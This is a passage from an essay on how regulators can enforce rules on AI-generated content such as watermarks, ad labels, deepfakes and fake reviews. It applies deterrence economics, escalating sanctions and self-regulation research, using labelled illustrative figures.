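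Regulating several stages has drawbacks as well as benefits. According to *Multiple Gatekeepers*, a law review article on securities fraud, earlier theory treated gatekeepers as working alone, when in practice several depend on one another and together form a web of protection. But each company may assume that another will catch the problem. A platform could blame a missing label on the provider, which could reply that the platform deleted the mark. An agency can settle the dispute by generating a file and checking it for the mark before and after upload.

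### Where the labels get lost

A chain of duties loses some outputs at every link. Suppose that 80% of outputs come from firms that comply with the marking rule. The marking works on 90% of those, 60% of the marks survive until publication, and platforms read half of the surviving marks and show viewers a label. All four figures are invented. The share of outputs that end up labelled is

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.216

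or about 22%, though no single link does worse than 50%.

| Link | Now | Labelled if this link improves by 10 points | Labelled if this link is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs from firms that comply | 80% | 24.3% | 27.0% |
| Outputs of those firms that carry a mark | 90% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Marks that survive to publication | 60% | 25.2% | 36.0% |
| Surviving marks that platforms read and show | 50% | 25.9% | 43.2% |

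Adding a percentage point to the step with the lowest rate increases the share of outputs on which viewers see labels the most, because that point is multiplied by the other three, higher rates. An agency that brought every provider into full compliance would raise that share by only about five percentage points. Platforms control the last step and much of the one before it, since they often delete metadata. If they raised the rates for both steps to 80%, viewers would see labels on 46% of outputs, more than twice as many as before.

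An agency needs to consider how much each case would increase labelling. Suppose one platform carries a fifth of all posts, and a case against it would raise the share of marks it reads and shows from 50% to 90%. Overall labelling would rise by about 3.5 percentage points. A case that makes a small provider with 1% of outputs start marking them would add 0.27 points. The platform case is therefore the better choice unless it takes about 13 times as much work, which could happen if the platform hires a large legal team. A similar case against a provider with 10% of outputs would add 2.7 points, nearly as much as the platform case.

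An EU authority may not have this choice, because Article 50 doesn't require platforms to read marks or show labels. The authority can improve the third link by pressing providers for marks that survive ordinary processing. Digital fingerprints could also help. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that a provider can calculate a fingerprint from each picture's pixels and store it in a database. A platform can then match an upload to the database and recover metadata that the file has lost. YouTube finds copyrighted material in a similar way. The drawback is that the database would cover everything customers have made.

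The calculation treats all outputs alike, but people who want to deceive will avoid the links that work. If only 30% of deceptive outputs came from compliant firms and only 20% of their marks survived, with the other two links unchanged, viewers would see labels on 2.7% of those outputs. Averages can also hide failures in particular languages. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which translation reduced detection of some text watermarks almost to chance, and note that neither the Chinese nor the EU rules require anyone to compare detection across languages. An agency should measure each link separately for the content that worries it most.

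### Choosing a stage for each case

An agency can choose where to bring a case by working through six steps.

1. Identify the fact that makes the output unlawful, and who has the evidence of it.
2. List the parties that the law binds, and drop the rest as defendants. They may still be useful as witnesses.
3. For each remaining party, estimate how many violations a successful case would stop and how many staff hours it would take.
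4. Reduce the first estimate by the share of violations likely to return through another supplier. If wrongdoers can replace this party in an afternoon, most of them will.
5. Consider what a mistake would do to innocent users, and whether they could appeal.
6. Pick the case that prevents the most harm per hour, then repeat the original test a few months later to see where the violators have gone.

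Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a case against a broker who sells 50,000 fake AI-written reviews a year takes 2,000 hours, and 40% of the reviews return through other brokers. The agency prevents 15 reviews per hour of work. A case against one shop that bought 500 reviews takes 300 hours, and 10% return, so the agency prevents 1.5 per hour, and the broker is the better target by a factor of ten. If 95% of the broker's reviews returned, that case would prevent only 1.25 per hour, and the shop would be a slightly better target.

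| Violation | Where to start | Main evidence | If that party is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing mark | System provider | Files the agency generated itself | The developer that supplies the model, or the site that hosts it, where the law binds them |
| Deceptive advertisement | Advertiser | Proof that the claim is false or the customer doesn't exist | The advertising platform and payment company |
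| Intimate deepfake | Platform carrying the image | The removal request and the time of removal | The service that makes such images, and the companies that process its payments |
| Fake review | Broker, or the business that bought it | Payments and messages ordering the review | The review site, for account records and voluntary removal |

When a mark is missing, the agency should first find out whether the content ever had one. If the provider's original file has the mark but the published copy doesn't, a case against the provider will probably fail.

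When a deceptive advertiser is anonymous or keeps returning under new names, an agency can act more effectively through the platform. It can start by asking the platform who paid for the advertisements. If one payment account funds 40 apparently separate brace sellers, closing that account could do more than filing 40 complaints about individual advertisements, provided the agency is ready to pursue the next account too.

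Enforcement against intimate deepfakes can't be based on numbers alone, because a single image can do severe harm within hours. Removal therefore has to come before the search for whoever made the image. A platform that removes it on time has met its duty, and the agency can turn to the service that generated it. If the same service appears in hundreds of complaints, test purchases can identify the companies that process its payments, as they did for the spam pharmacies.

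In US fake review cases, the maker of the AI writing tool is usually a poor target while the FTC stands by its decision to set aside the Rytr order. Section 230 largely protects the review site, but the site can see which accounts post reviews for many unrelated shops, and those accounts may lead back to a single broker.

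## Choosing targets when few violators can be reached

An agency that has decided to pursue advertisers still has to choose which ones. Most compliance has to come from firms the agency never contacts, so it also needs some idea of why a firm would obey a rarely enforced rule.

### The deterrence condition

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. For someone who is indifferent to risk, this comes down to comparing two amounts. The person complies if

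*p* × *f* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of having to pay a penalty, *f* is the size of the penalty and *g* is the gain from violating. The economist Heyes applies the same condition to firms, and notes that their costs of compliance differ, so a given threat will persuade some firms and not others.

Suppose an influencer earns an extra $500 by hiding a brand's payment for a post. If the fine is $50,120, an earlier FTC maximum, the influencer is better off disclosing the payment when the chance of a fine exceeds 500/50,120, or just under 1%. At the current maximum of $53,088, the threshold is 0.94%. That maximum dates from January 2025. The Federal Maritime Commission (2026) explains that it kept its own penalties at 2025 levels because there was no cost-of-living adjustment for 2026.

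The gain here is only the extra money from hiding the payment. If the brand would pay $400 for an openly sponsored post and $500 for a disguised one, the gain is $100, and a chance of about 0.2% of being penalized would be enough to deter the violation.

Even a 1% risk is hard to achieve. If each of the FTC's 49 consumer protection complaints in fiscal 2025 had concerned a single undisclosed post and ended in the maximum fine, the agency could have created a 0.94% risk for only about 5,200 such posts. It can deter more violations when one case covers everything a violator has done. An influencer who has gained $50,000 from 100 undisclosed posts risks a fine of $5.3 million, so the required chance of a case is still 0.94%, but it now applies to each influencer instead of each post, and there are far fewer influencers than posts.

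Becker pointed out that high fines can save money. If an agency halves the chance of punishment and doubles the fine, the expected fine, *p* × *f*, stays the same, but the agency needs fewer investigators. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of an enormous fine. But Becker noted that people who like taking risks respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and early studies of seven serious crimes in US states suggested that offenders responded this way. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when a penalty seems excessive.

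Many publishers of AI outputs would pay far less than the legal maximum. The $53,088 is the most the FTC can seek per violation in litigation, according to The National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026). If a court reduced it to $2,000, the chance of paying would have to exceed 25% to deter the influencer with $500 to gain. If the influencer could never pay more than $400, even a certain fine would leave them $100 ahead. The FTC also can't normally fine an advertiser for deception alone, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $50,120* explains, though it can for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. The owner of an untraceable anonymous account is very unlikely to pay a fine of any size.

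People also act on the odds of punishment they imagine, which may be quite wrong. Telle's *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* describes a small field experiment with Norwegian firms in which announcing more frequent audits had no effect on compliance, but firms complied substantially more after an actual audit. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, cite a warning that accurate information may even reduce compliance among people who overestimate the risk of punishment. An agency that brings 49 cases a year would therefore do better to talk about the particular practices it will pursue than about the average risk.

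### Harrington's two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington noted that US factories seemed to comply with pollution rules much of the time, even though regulators seldom inspected them and rarely fined the violators they found. If fines were the only reason to comply, far more factories should have broken the rules.

Harrington showed that an agency can get more compliance from small fines by treating firms according to their records. It divides them into a lightly watched group and a heavily watched group, which faces more frequent inspections and higher fines. A firm caught violating in the lightly watched group moves to the heavily watched one, and can return only after an inspector finds it complying. Firms in the heavily watched group therefore comply both to avoid the fine and to return to the lightly watched group.

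In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model on 114 students who played firms. In one version, complying cost 200 experimental dollars per round, and the rules were as follows.

| | Lightly watched group | Heavily watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
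| After an inspector finds a violation | Move to the heavily watched group | Stay |
| After an inspector finds compliance | Stay | 90% chance of moving back |

A firm in the heavily watched group that considered only the current round would violate, because the expected fine is 150 and complying costs 200. But if it keeps violating, it will never leave the group and will pay an average of 150 per round. If it complies, it will probably soon return to the lightly watched group, where it can violate at an expected cost of 10 per round until an inspector catches it again.

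The experiment had a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Under the model's formulas, a firm that starts in the heavily watched group then has a total expected cost of 2,000 if it always complies, 1,500 if it never does, and 877 if it complies only while heavily watched. The last strategy is the cheapest only because the firm has a 90% chance of leaving that group after a clean inspection. If that chance were 10%, the strategy would cost 1,737, and the firm would do better never to comply.

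If every firm followed the cheapest strategy, about 31% of them would be in the heavily watched group at any time, all complying, and the agency would inspect about 29% of firms each round. If the agency instead spread those inspections evenly and charged everyone the higher fine, the expected fine would be about 88, and no firm would pay 200 to comply. Sorting the firms therefore raises compliance from zero to 31% without extra inspections, although the other 69% still break the rule.

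The students complied 63% of the time in the heavily watched group, where the model predicts 100%, and 11% of the time in the other group, where it predicts zero. They violated more when complying cost more or when the chance of moving back was lower, but their behaviour changed more gradually than predicted. If firms behaved like the students, overall compliance would still settle at about 31%, because more firms would be in the heavily watched group at any time.

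A stricter version of the scheme adds a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. Cason and Gangadharan explain that this can greatly reduce violations if inspectors never make mistakes. If inspectors sometimes mistake compliance for a violation, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the agency has to inspect all of them in every round. An AI detector will have false positives, so an agency that relies on one should always give firms a way to leave the group.

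### Was there ever a puzzle?

Later researchers doubted that firms complied as much as Harrington's puzzle implied. *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) traced the claim through the literature and found that several papers relied only on Harrington or on his sources. Some studies of lax enforcement had reported violation rates far above 50%.

Norway's figures looked like another example of the puzzle. The pollution authority waited about 27 months on average between inspections of firms that had to file annual reports, and it seldom fined the violators it caught, yet serious violations were rare. Nyborg and Telle found a simpler explanation. Firms often committed minor violations, which the authority treated leniently, and mostly avoided serious ones, for which it could credibly threaten harsh punishment. Inspections were also more effective than their frequency suggests, because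 inspectors could spend several days at a firm and checked equipment and procedures, which are hard to fix quickly.

Other economists questioned Harrington's explanation. In *Regulatory dealing*, Heyes and Rickman (1999) proposed that an agency may tolerate violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's result doesn't necessarily hold if firms differ and the agency doesn't know their compliance costs. In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) found that an agency would need fewer inspections if it moved firms into the heavily watched group at random and let them out only after a clean inspection.

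Treating repeat violators more harshly can reduce harm without raising total fines. The US Environmental Protection Agency does this with air pollution, designating repeat offenders as high-priority violators and imposing high fines on them. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated that without the harsher treatment, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Keeping damage at its current level without it would require fines to rise by 519%. These figures depend on the assumptions of a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment.

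For example, an authority could test every image generator provider once a year, move any that fail to monthly testing, and return them to annual testing after three clean results.

### Concentrated enforcement

Harrington's scheme sorts firms by their past behaviour. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, who studied crime policy, proposed in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) that an agency with little capacity should concentrate it on a few potential offenders at a time, preferably after warning them. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), Kleiman compared the problem to a classroom. A teacher can deal with one child who throws a spitball, but not with eight children misbehaving at once, so the same class with the same teacher can stay orderly or chaotic depending on how the year began.

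Suppose 100 advertisers each gain 10 by leaving out a required label. The fine is 40, and the agency can bring ten cases a quarter. If all 100 violate and the agency picks its cases at random, each advertiser has a 10% chance of being fined. The expected fine is 4, less than the gain of 10, so they all keep violating, even if the agency fines ten of them every quarter for years.

Now suppose the agency writes to ten named firms that it will check them first and fine any that violate. Each now expects to lose 40 by violating, so all ten comply. The agency hasn't used any of its ten cases, and next quarter it can write to ten more firms. It has to keep the first ten at the top of its list, so that any that went back to violating would be fined first. As long as they comply, this takes little beyond the work of checking them.

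The agency doesn't need to write to all 100 firms. Ten cases bring at most 400 in fines, so if it chooses at random among *n* violators, each expects to lose 400/*n*. This exceeds 10 once fewer than 40 violators remain. After seven quarters, 70 firms comply and each of the other 30 expects to lose 13.3 by violating, so they should comply without receiving a letter. For the same reason, the agency could begin with a larger group.

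| Firms that receive a letter | Threat to each if all of them violate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 39 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 4 |

Writing to 39 firms would be fastest in theory, but if the agency lost one of its ten cases, the threat would fall to 9.2 and all 39 firms could profitably keep violating. Writing to 20 would be a reasonable compromise, since the threat would be twice the gain from violating.

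Kleiman also argued that a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect. In this example, 26 cases in one quarter would raise the threat facing all 100 firms to 10.4. If the firms then complied, the agency could return to ten cases a quarter and still punish any that relapsed. A legislature with money to spare for only one year might therefore get more from a short, intense campaign than from spreading it over ten years.

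In theory the agency could publish a complete ranking on the first day. The top ten firms would comply because they would certainly be punished otherwise. The 11th would expect them to comply, realise it was next in line, and comply too, and so on down to the 100th. But this requires every firm to trust the reasoning of all the firms above it, which is a lot to expect.

### A test on taxpayers in Lima

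In 2021, Kapon and colleagues tested a step-by-step version on 13,432 people who were late paying property tax in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima. The district could order banks to seize money from only about 400 of them a month. Its usual method was to tell everyone at once that they were late, send most of them a formal legal notice, wait about three months, and then seize money, mainly from those who owed the most.

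The researchers randomly assigned some taxpayers to the usual method and the others to a ranking that was updated every week. The district gave the top 400 a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would seize the money. It told the next 400 that it would seize the money within 12 weeks. The rest learned only what they owed, the penalty for paying late, and that they could move up the list. Whenever somebody paid, another taxpayer took their place.

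Over five months, the district collected 9.2% more from the ranked taxpayers than from those handled under the usual method, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. It seized money 533 times under the ranking and 531 times under the usual method, but sent the ranked taxpayers about a third as many notices.

This is a gain from the same number of seizures, but it is far smaller than the jump from no compliance to full compliance in the example of the 100 advertisers. The district usually collects most of what people owe eventually, so there was less room to improve. People also took time to respond, which kept places at the top of the list occupied. The formal legal notices, which the district enforced only weakly, increased payment about as much as being in the top group did. Taxpayers who carefully calculated their risk would have responded less to the notices.

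The six-week deadline greatly increased the chance that people paid, while the 12-week promise had little effect. Those in the lowest group became slightly less likely to pay. An agency writing to advertisers should therefore set short deadlines and avoid telling firms that they are at the back of the queue.

The regulator must also make sure the firms know about the threat. In police programmes that use similar methods against gun violence, officers warn the people concerned directly, according to the review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*. Such programmes can also rank offences instead of people. Kapon and colleagues describe Operation Ceasefire, in which police publicly promised to deal with homicides in the order they occurred, so no gang wanted to be the first to kill. An advertising regulator could similarly promise to pursue the first firms to use an invented doctor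 after a certain date, without having to list them in advance.

### Where the method fits AI outputs

The Lima district knew who owed the tax, where to find them and whether they had paid. An agency enforcing an output rule has this information about only some violators.

| | Can the agency list them? | Do they keep the same identity? | Can it see a relapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of image apps | Mostly, from app stores and search results | Usually, because a new app has no ratings or customers | Yes, by generating new files |
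| Large advertisers | Yes, from advertising records | Yes, because the brand is valuable | Often, from their new advertisements |
| Throwaway accounts | No | No | Only as what looks like a new account |

The method should work best on app providers, at least for marking rules. An agency could write to ten providers, generate 385 pictures with each app a month later, and know which had complied. Large advertisers are slightly harder to check because agency staff have to recognise which new advertisements contain AI-made people, but a company that spends millions promoting its name is unlikely to abandon it to avoid adding a label.

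The method fails against throwaway accounts even if the agency acts quickly. In the earlier example, the fine was 40 and the gain from violating was 10. If the owner can abandon an account and open another for 1, the owner loses only 1 and still profits from violating. The agency also never frees up capacity, because owners replace the ten accounts it closes this quarter with ten new ones. As with the spam sellers, the agency would do better to pursue the payment companies or platforms that the accounts rely on, where the law allows. Some small app providers behave more like throwaway accounts, and for them the app store may be the better target.

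A relapse must also be reasonably easy to detect. If the agency noticed only one in five violations by the firms it had written to, the threat would be worth 8 instead of 40, and the firms would ignore the letter. The agency needs to catch more than a quarter of violations. Fining innocent firms also weakens the threat, because a firm that expects a fine either way has less reason to comply. If the agency caught 30% of violations but also fined 10% of compliant firms, complying would reduce a firm's risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points, and the threat would again be worth 8.

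Working through a list also takes time, so firms near the bottom can break the rules for a year or more before anyone contacts them. That delay may be acceptable for unlabelled furniture advertisements but not for fake medical advice. An earlier report for the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, recommended concentrating enforcement by type of offence, time and place as well as by offender. An agency could, for example, spend a quarter on invented doctors, or the last month before an election on fake recordings of candidates. Its list would then be short enough for it to contact everyone on it.

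### Whom to put first

In theory, concentrated enforcement would work with any order of targets, even alphabetical, if firms believed the regulator would follow it. But some orders prevent more harm along the way.

The most obvious approach is to start with the most harmful violations. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied US workplace safety inspections, some of which the regulator had assigned at random. An inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (9%) over five years. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would help most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most expected injuries. An agency with no data on the effects of its enforcement can therefore reasonably start by ranking violations by their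 likely harm.

Some of the people who do the most harm, such as anonymous makers of fake nudes, are the hardest to deter. In Lima, Kapon and colleagues ranked people by how much the district could expect to collect relative to how often it would have to seize the money. Suppose an agency ranks advertisers the same way and brings a case whenever one ignores a warning (the figures here are invented). One type of advertiser does 100 units of harm and has a 90% chance of complying when warned, while another does 300 units and has a 50% chance. For each case it expects to bring, the agency can warn ten of the first type and prevent 900 units through voluntary compliance, or warn two of the second and prevent 300. It should warn the less harmful advertisers first, because so few of them would require a case.

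The Lima simulations suggest that an agency with some spare capacity could do without this refinement. Ranking people only by what they owed would have raised revenue by 12.3%, compared with 10.8% for the more complicated ranking, but with 595 seizures instead of 547. The simpler ranking is also easier to explain.

Ranking violations only by harm works poorly for labelling rules, because most missing labels do little damage individually. If an agency always puts these cases last, publishers will learn that they can safely leave out labels, much as Norwegian firms seem to have learned about minor pollution violations. The agency should also pursue a few ordinary violations each year, chosen at random.

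Audience reach is easier to measure than harm, and an agency can use it to rule out the many posts that almost nobody sees. But reach is a poor guide to some of the worst cases, since a fake nude that circulates among only 30 classmates can ruin a teenager's year.

Firms can also manipulate a reach rule. If an agency examines only campaigns with more than a million views, an advertiser can run the same video from 20 accounts with 60,000 views each. The agency can add up the views of all accounts with the same payer. It can also choose cases by a lottery in which the chance of selection rises gradually with reach, so that a firm would gain little by staying just below a particular number. The agency also shouldn't publish its exact scoring formula. It can tell a firm that it is on the list without revealing ways to get off other than complying.

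Repeat offending is a good reason to watch a firm closely, as the pollution evidence suggests, but the number of past violations is misleading on its own. An advertiser that omits the label from 1% of its 100,000 advertisements has 1,000 violations, while one that omits it from all ten of its advertisements has ten. The agency should look at the rate as well as the total. Records also depend on inspections, so a firm the agency has often inspected will have a longer record than an equally bad firm it has never checked, and a violator with a new name will have no record.

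Some cases are worth bringing because a court ruling would resolve a question for everyone, such as whether an "AI-generated" label is enough when an invented customer praises a product. A small agency can bring very few of these, because they may take years and defendants often have good lawyers. The defendant may also settle, as Rytr did, leaving the question unanswered. If the agency loses, every other firm can cite the ruling. The agency should choose a case with clear facts and a sympathetic victim, and bring it only if a win would make the law more useful than it is while uncertain.

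Any firm that receives a letter can ask why its competitors didn't, and the question is more serious when the outputs are political. If eight of the first ten letters about election deepfakes went to supporters of the opposition, many people would assume the government had chosen them for their politics, even if those eight had the largest audiences. An agency can reduce this risk by writing down its ranking rule before it looks at any names, having staff score violations without knowing who published them, and recording why it didn't pursue the others.

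The agency can also rank firms with similar scores at random. This does not weaken deterrence, because the firms at the top of the list have the same reason to comply however they got there. It also lets the agency test whether its letters work by comparing the firms it contacted first with those still waiting.

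## Escalating from advice to penalties

An agency that writes to ten advertisers and fines those that ignore the letter is using two steps, a warning and a penalty. Most regulators have other steps available, and the order matters because the harsher ones usually take far more staff time. The best-known advice on that order, from *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), is to begin with persuasion, move to harsher measures only when a firm doesn't cooperate, and ease off once it does.

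They picture the measures as a pyramid. Their example starts with persuasion at the base and rises through a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution and suspension of the firm's licence to permanent loss of the licence. The width of each layer represents how much of the agency's enforcement happens there, so most cases end at the bottom and very few reach the top.

Regulators start with advice partly to save staff time. A mine inspectorate that prosecutes every violation will have its staff in court when they could be inspecting mines. But Ayres and Braithwaite also think that punishing first makes some firms behave worse. During years of interviewing executives and watching inspectors work, Braithwaite met nursing home managers who agreed to expensive changes in places where the regulator never prosecuted anyone. Such managers resent being treated as crooks and may stop helping.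 Nursing home inspectors in Australia and the United States got a useful tip from staff on almost every visit, and staff tell a confrontational inspector less. Under a rule on AI outputs, an engineer might mention to an inspector that the watermark fails on exported video.

Persuasion still needs to be backed by the threat of penalties. Chester Bowles, who worked on US price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5%. These were one official's impressions, but they explain why the penalties at the top of the pyramid matter even to firms that will never face them.

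A severe sanction isn't always a believable threat. If a broadcasting regulator's only real power is to take a station off the air, it can't use that power over a minor breach, and the station knows this. So an agency needs a range of measures that escalate from mild to severe. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found a group that had enormous powers, such as the central bank's power to take over other banks, but almost never used them. This fits the theory, though the data couldn't show whether these agencies got better results than the rest.

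### Why cooperating first can beat constant punishment

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) showed that this advice can make sense even if firms care only about money. In his game, a factory decides each year whether to comply in good faith or evade the rules. The agency decides whether to enforce every rule to the letter or be flexible, for example by accepting a cheaper method that cuts as much pollution. His figures are partly hypothetical and partly rough estimates from two California air pollution cases.

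| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Costs the firm $2 million; cuts 100 tons of pollution | Costs the firm $4 million; cuts 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Costs the firm $1 million; cuts 50 tons | Costs the firm $3 million; cuts 75 tons |

If the two meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So they end up in the bottom right corner, with lawyers on both sides, although both would prefer the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

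If the agency always punishes, the firm evades every year, because it expects strict treatment whatever it does, and evading costs $3 million while complying costs $4 million. If the agency is always flexible, it does even worse, getting only 50 tons.

An agency that deals with the firm every year can do better with a strategy called tit for tat. The agency is flexible in the first year, and after that only if the firm complied the year before. Scholz assumes that the firm values a dollar next year at about 80 cents today. By his formulas, always complying costs the firm the equivalent of $10 million today, compared with $11.7 million for complying every other year and $13 million for never complying. The firm therefore complies, and the agency gets 100 tons a year, compared with 75 under constant punishment.

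This works only if the firm cares enough about the future. Let *w* be the value today of a dollar next year, multiplied by the chance that the firm and the agency will meet again. Complying is the firm's cheapest strategy if

*w* > (*r* − *t*) / (*s* − *r*) and *w* > (*s* − *p*) / (*p* − *t*)

where *t* is the cost of cheating a flexible agency, *r* the cost when both cooperate, *p* the cost when neither does, and *s* the cost of complying under a strict agency. With the figures in the table, both fractions equal 0.5. The condition on the right concerns a firm that has already cheated. It must get through one expensive year, complying while the agency is still strict, before flexible treatment resumes. An agency that never forgave would give it no reason to do so.

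### A pyramid for a missing label

Suppose a country requires system providers to put a visible label on realistic AI-made videos, as China does, and the agency has found 1,000 apps without the label. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Step | What the agency does | Apps still breaking the rule | Staff hours per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Publishes examples and a simple test | 1,000 | 0.1 |
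| Private notice | Sends the provider its own unlabelled videos and a 14-day deadline | 400 | 2 |
| Public warning | Names the app and describes the problem | 100 | 10 |
| Binding undertaking | Accepts a signed promise that a court can enforce | 40 | 40 |
| Fine | Takes more than the provider gained | 15 | 300 |
| Order to withdraw the product | Stops the provider from offering the app | 3 | 600 |

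The whole programme takes 9,800 hours, or a year's work for between five and six people. Fining all 1,000 providers at 300 hours each would take 300,000 hours, or a year's work for about 167 people.

The savings depend on providers believing that the agency will use the last two steps. If they doubted that it would ever fine them, and each of the four earlier steps persuaded only half as large a share of them to comply, about 210 apps would still be breaking the rule when the agency began issuing fines. Those fines alone would take about 63,000 hours.

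Two invented providers show how the steps differ. Larch's app labels its videos, but the label disappears when a user exports one. Its staff had read the guidance but hadn't thought about exports. The agency sends Larch 20 unlabelled files, an engineer fixes the fault within nine days, and the agency makes 20 new videos to check the fix. It then closes the case, having spent about two hours on it.

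Brindle earns €40,000 a month from a subscription that removes the label. It ignores the guidance and answers the private notice by saying that it has fixed the problem, but a test account with a paid subscription shows that it hasn't. After the public warning, Brindle restores the label for five weeks and then drops it again.

When the agency threatens a fine, Brindle signs an undertaking to label every realistic video, run weekly tests and send the agency the results. This helps the agency even if Brindle is lying, because the undertaking spells out what Brindle must do. A later case can then focus on whether Brindle kept its promise, with less argument about what the law required. Brindle breaks the promise too. By then it has earned €240,000 from unlabelled videos, so a €100,000 fine would leave it well ahead. The agency fines it €600,000 and, if the subscription stays on sale, orders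 the app off the market.

Brindle could have stopped the escalation at any step by complying. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow the advice "Forgive but never forget" from the political theorist Robert Goodin. After a few months without violations, the agency should go back to treating Brindle like other providers, but staff should still have access to its file, and the next private notice could have a five-day deadline.

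Brindle also profited from every month the agency spent on the gentler steps. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss work by Langbein and Kerwin, who found that a firm able to negotiate with its regulator will often put off complying, because delay is cheap and may win concessions. An agency can remove much of the gain from delay by calculating fines from the date of the private notice and telling the firm so at the start.

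Some cases should skip the lower steps. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, his own summary of the theory, describes starting low as a presumption. A service that makes fake nudes of schoolchildren, for example, shouldn't get a private notice and 14 more days to operate.

### A seat for public-interest groups

Friendly dealings between an agency and a firm can turn into capture, in which the agency starts to serve the industry it should be controlling. The Australian agencies were more likely to cooperate with firms and avoid prosecution when they regulated a few companies in one industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting, and when many inspectors had come from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the same conditions make capture and even bribery easier. The EU's AI Office has reason to worry about capture because it deals with a few large companies in one industry.

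Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is to give a public-interest group a formal role. The group would see everything the agency sees, sit in on negotiations with the firm, and be able to sue or prosecute when the agency won't. It could then bring cases the agency has no time for and complain loudly about a bad deal. The group can have its own interests at stake, and Ayres and Braithwaite suggest trade unions for workplace safety and even an association of car rental companies for car quality. For the invented surgeon and the knee brace, it could be a patients' charity or rival brace makers.

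The AI Act lets people complain to the authorities, but a complaint doesn't give them a part in negotiations. Giving a group a full role would also carry risks. A firm could win over the group as easily as the agency, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for the role. Groups would also need money and technical help to make much use of a right to see documents. Access to some documents should be limited, because anyone who obtained the secret key to a watermark might be able to forge it.

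### Rules that firms write for themselves

The other proposal, which Braithwaite had first made a decade earlier, shifts most of the checking to the firm. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, he considered modest increases in enforcement budgets unlikely to fix the failure to control corporate crime. Under his scheme, each company writes its own detailed rules, and the agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The company then pays for its own inspectors. If management overrules the inspectors, the head of compliance must tell the agency or face prosecution. Breaking the approved rules is also an offence.

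The provider of an image generator might promise to test 385 new files a week, publish the failure rate and fix any fault within ten days. The agency would then check that the provider's testers were competent and independent, and would no longer have to test every provider's files itself. It would spend most of its time on companies whose managers kept overruling their testers. The EU's Code of Practice works partly this way, though it is voluntary and the same for every provider.

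A company's own inspectors can run tests that outsiders can't. A manager at a drug company told Braithwaite that he slipped weak samples into the production line to see whether his laboratory staff would catch them. An AI company could test its staff the same way with unmarked files. But a two-person app company can't run a compliance department, so Ayres and Braithwaite would keep direct inspection for small firms. They also suggest a set of default rules that small firms can follow and larger firms can replace with their own if the agency agrees.

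American advertising has a looser version of this. The National Advertising Division, an industry self-regulator, reviews claims in national advertising, often after a competitor complains. Advertisers take part voluntarily and it can't fine them, but it can refer them to the FTC if they refuse to take part or to follow its recommendations. The FTC then receives a prepared file on a firm that has already refused a milder remedy. This falls short of Braithwaite's scheme because ignoring a recommendation isn't itself illegal. The FTC still has to prove deception, and it may decide to give other cases priority.

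Any system that relies on a firm's own inspectors must settle who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly assigned some plants to a reformed system in which the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and the auditors had a reason to report accurately.

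The auditors in the reformed system told the truth more often and wrongly passed a much smaller share of plants. The plants also cut their emissions, which matters more, because better reporting could have left the air as dirty as before. Duflo and colleagues changed both the auditors' independence and their incentives, so the results don't show that changing who pays would be enough. But the lesson carries over fairly well to watermarks. If Brindle could hire its own auditor, nobody should put much trust in the report. An agency could instead charge every provider a fee, assign the auditors itself, and recheck some of their work by generating new files.

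### How well escalation has worked

Researchers have rarely tested the pyramid as a whole. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked Australian firms how the regulator had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation. They found little sign that the regulator had played tit for tat. Where it had, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better and none that their attitudes improved. A style closer to restorative justice, which relies on dialogue and repairing harm, was associated with better attitudes but no clear change in behaviour.

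This is weak support for the theory, but it is hard to call it a refutation because the regulator barely used the method. It does suggest that the method is hard to follow in practice.

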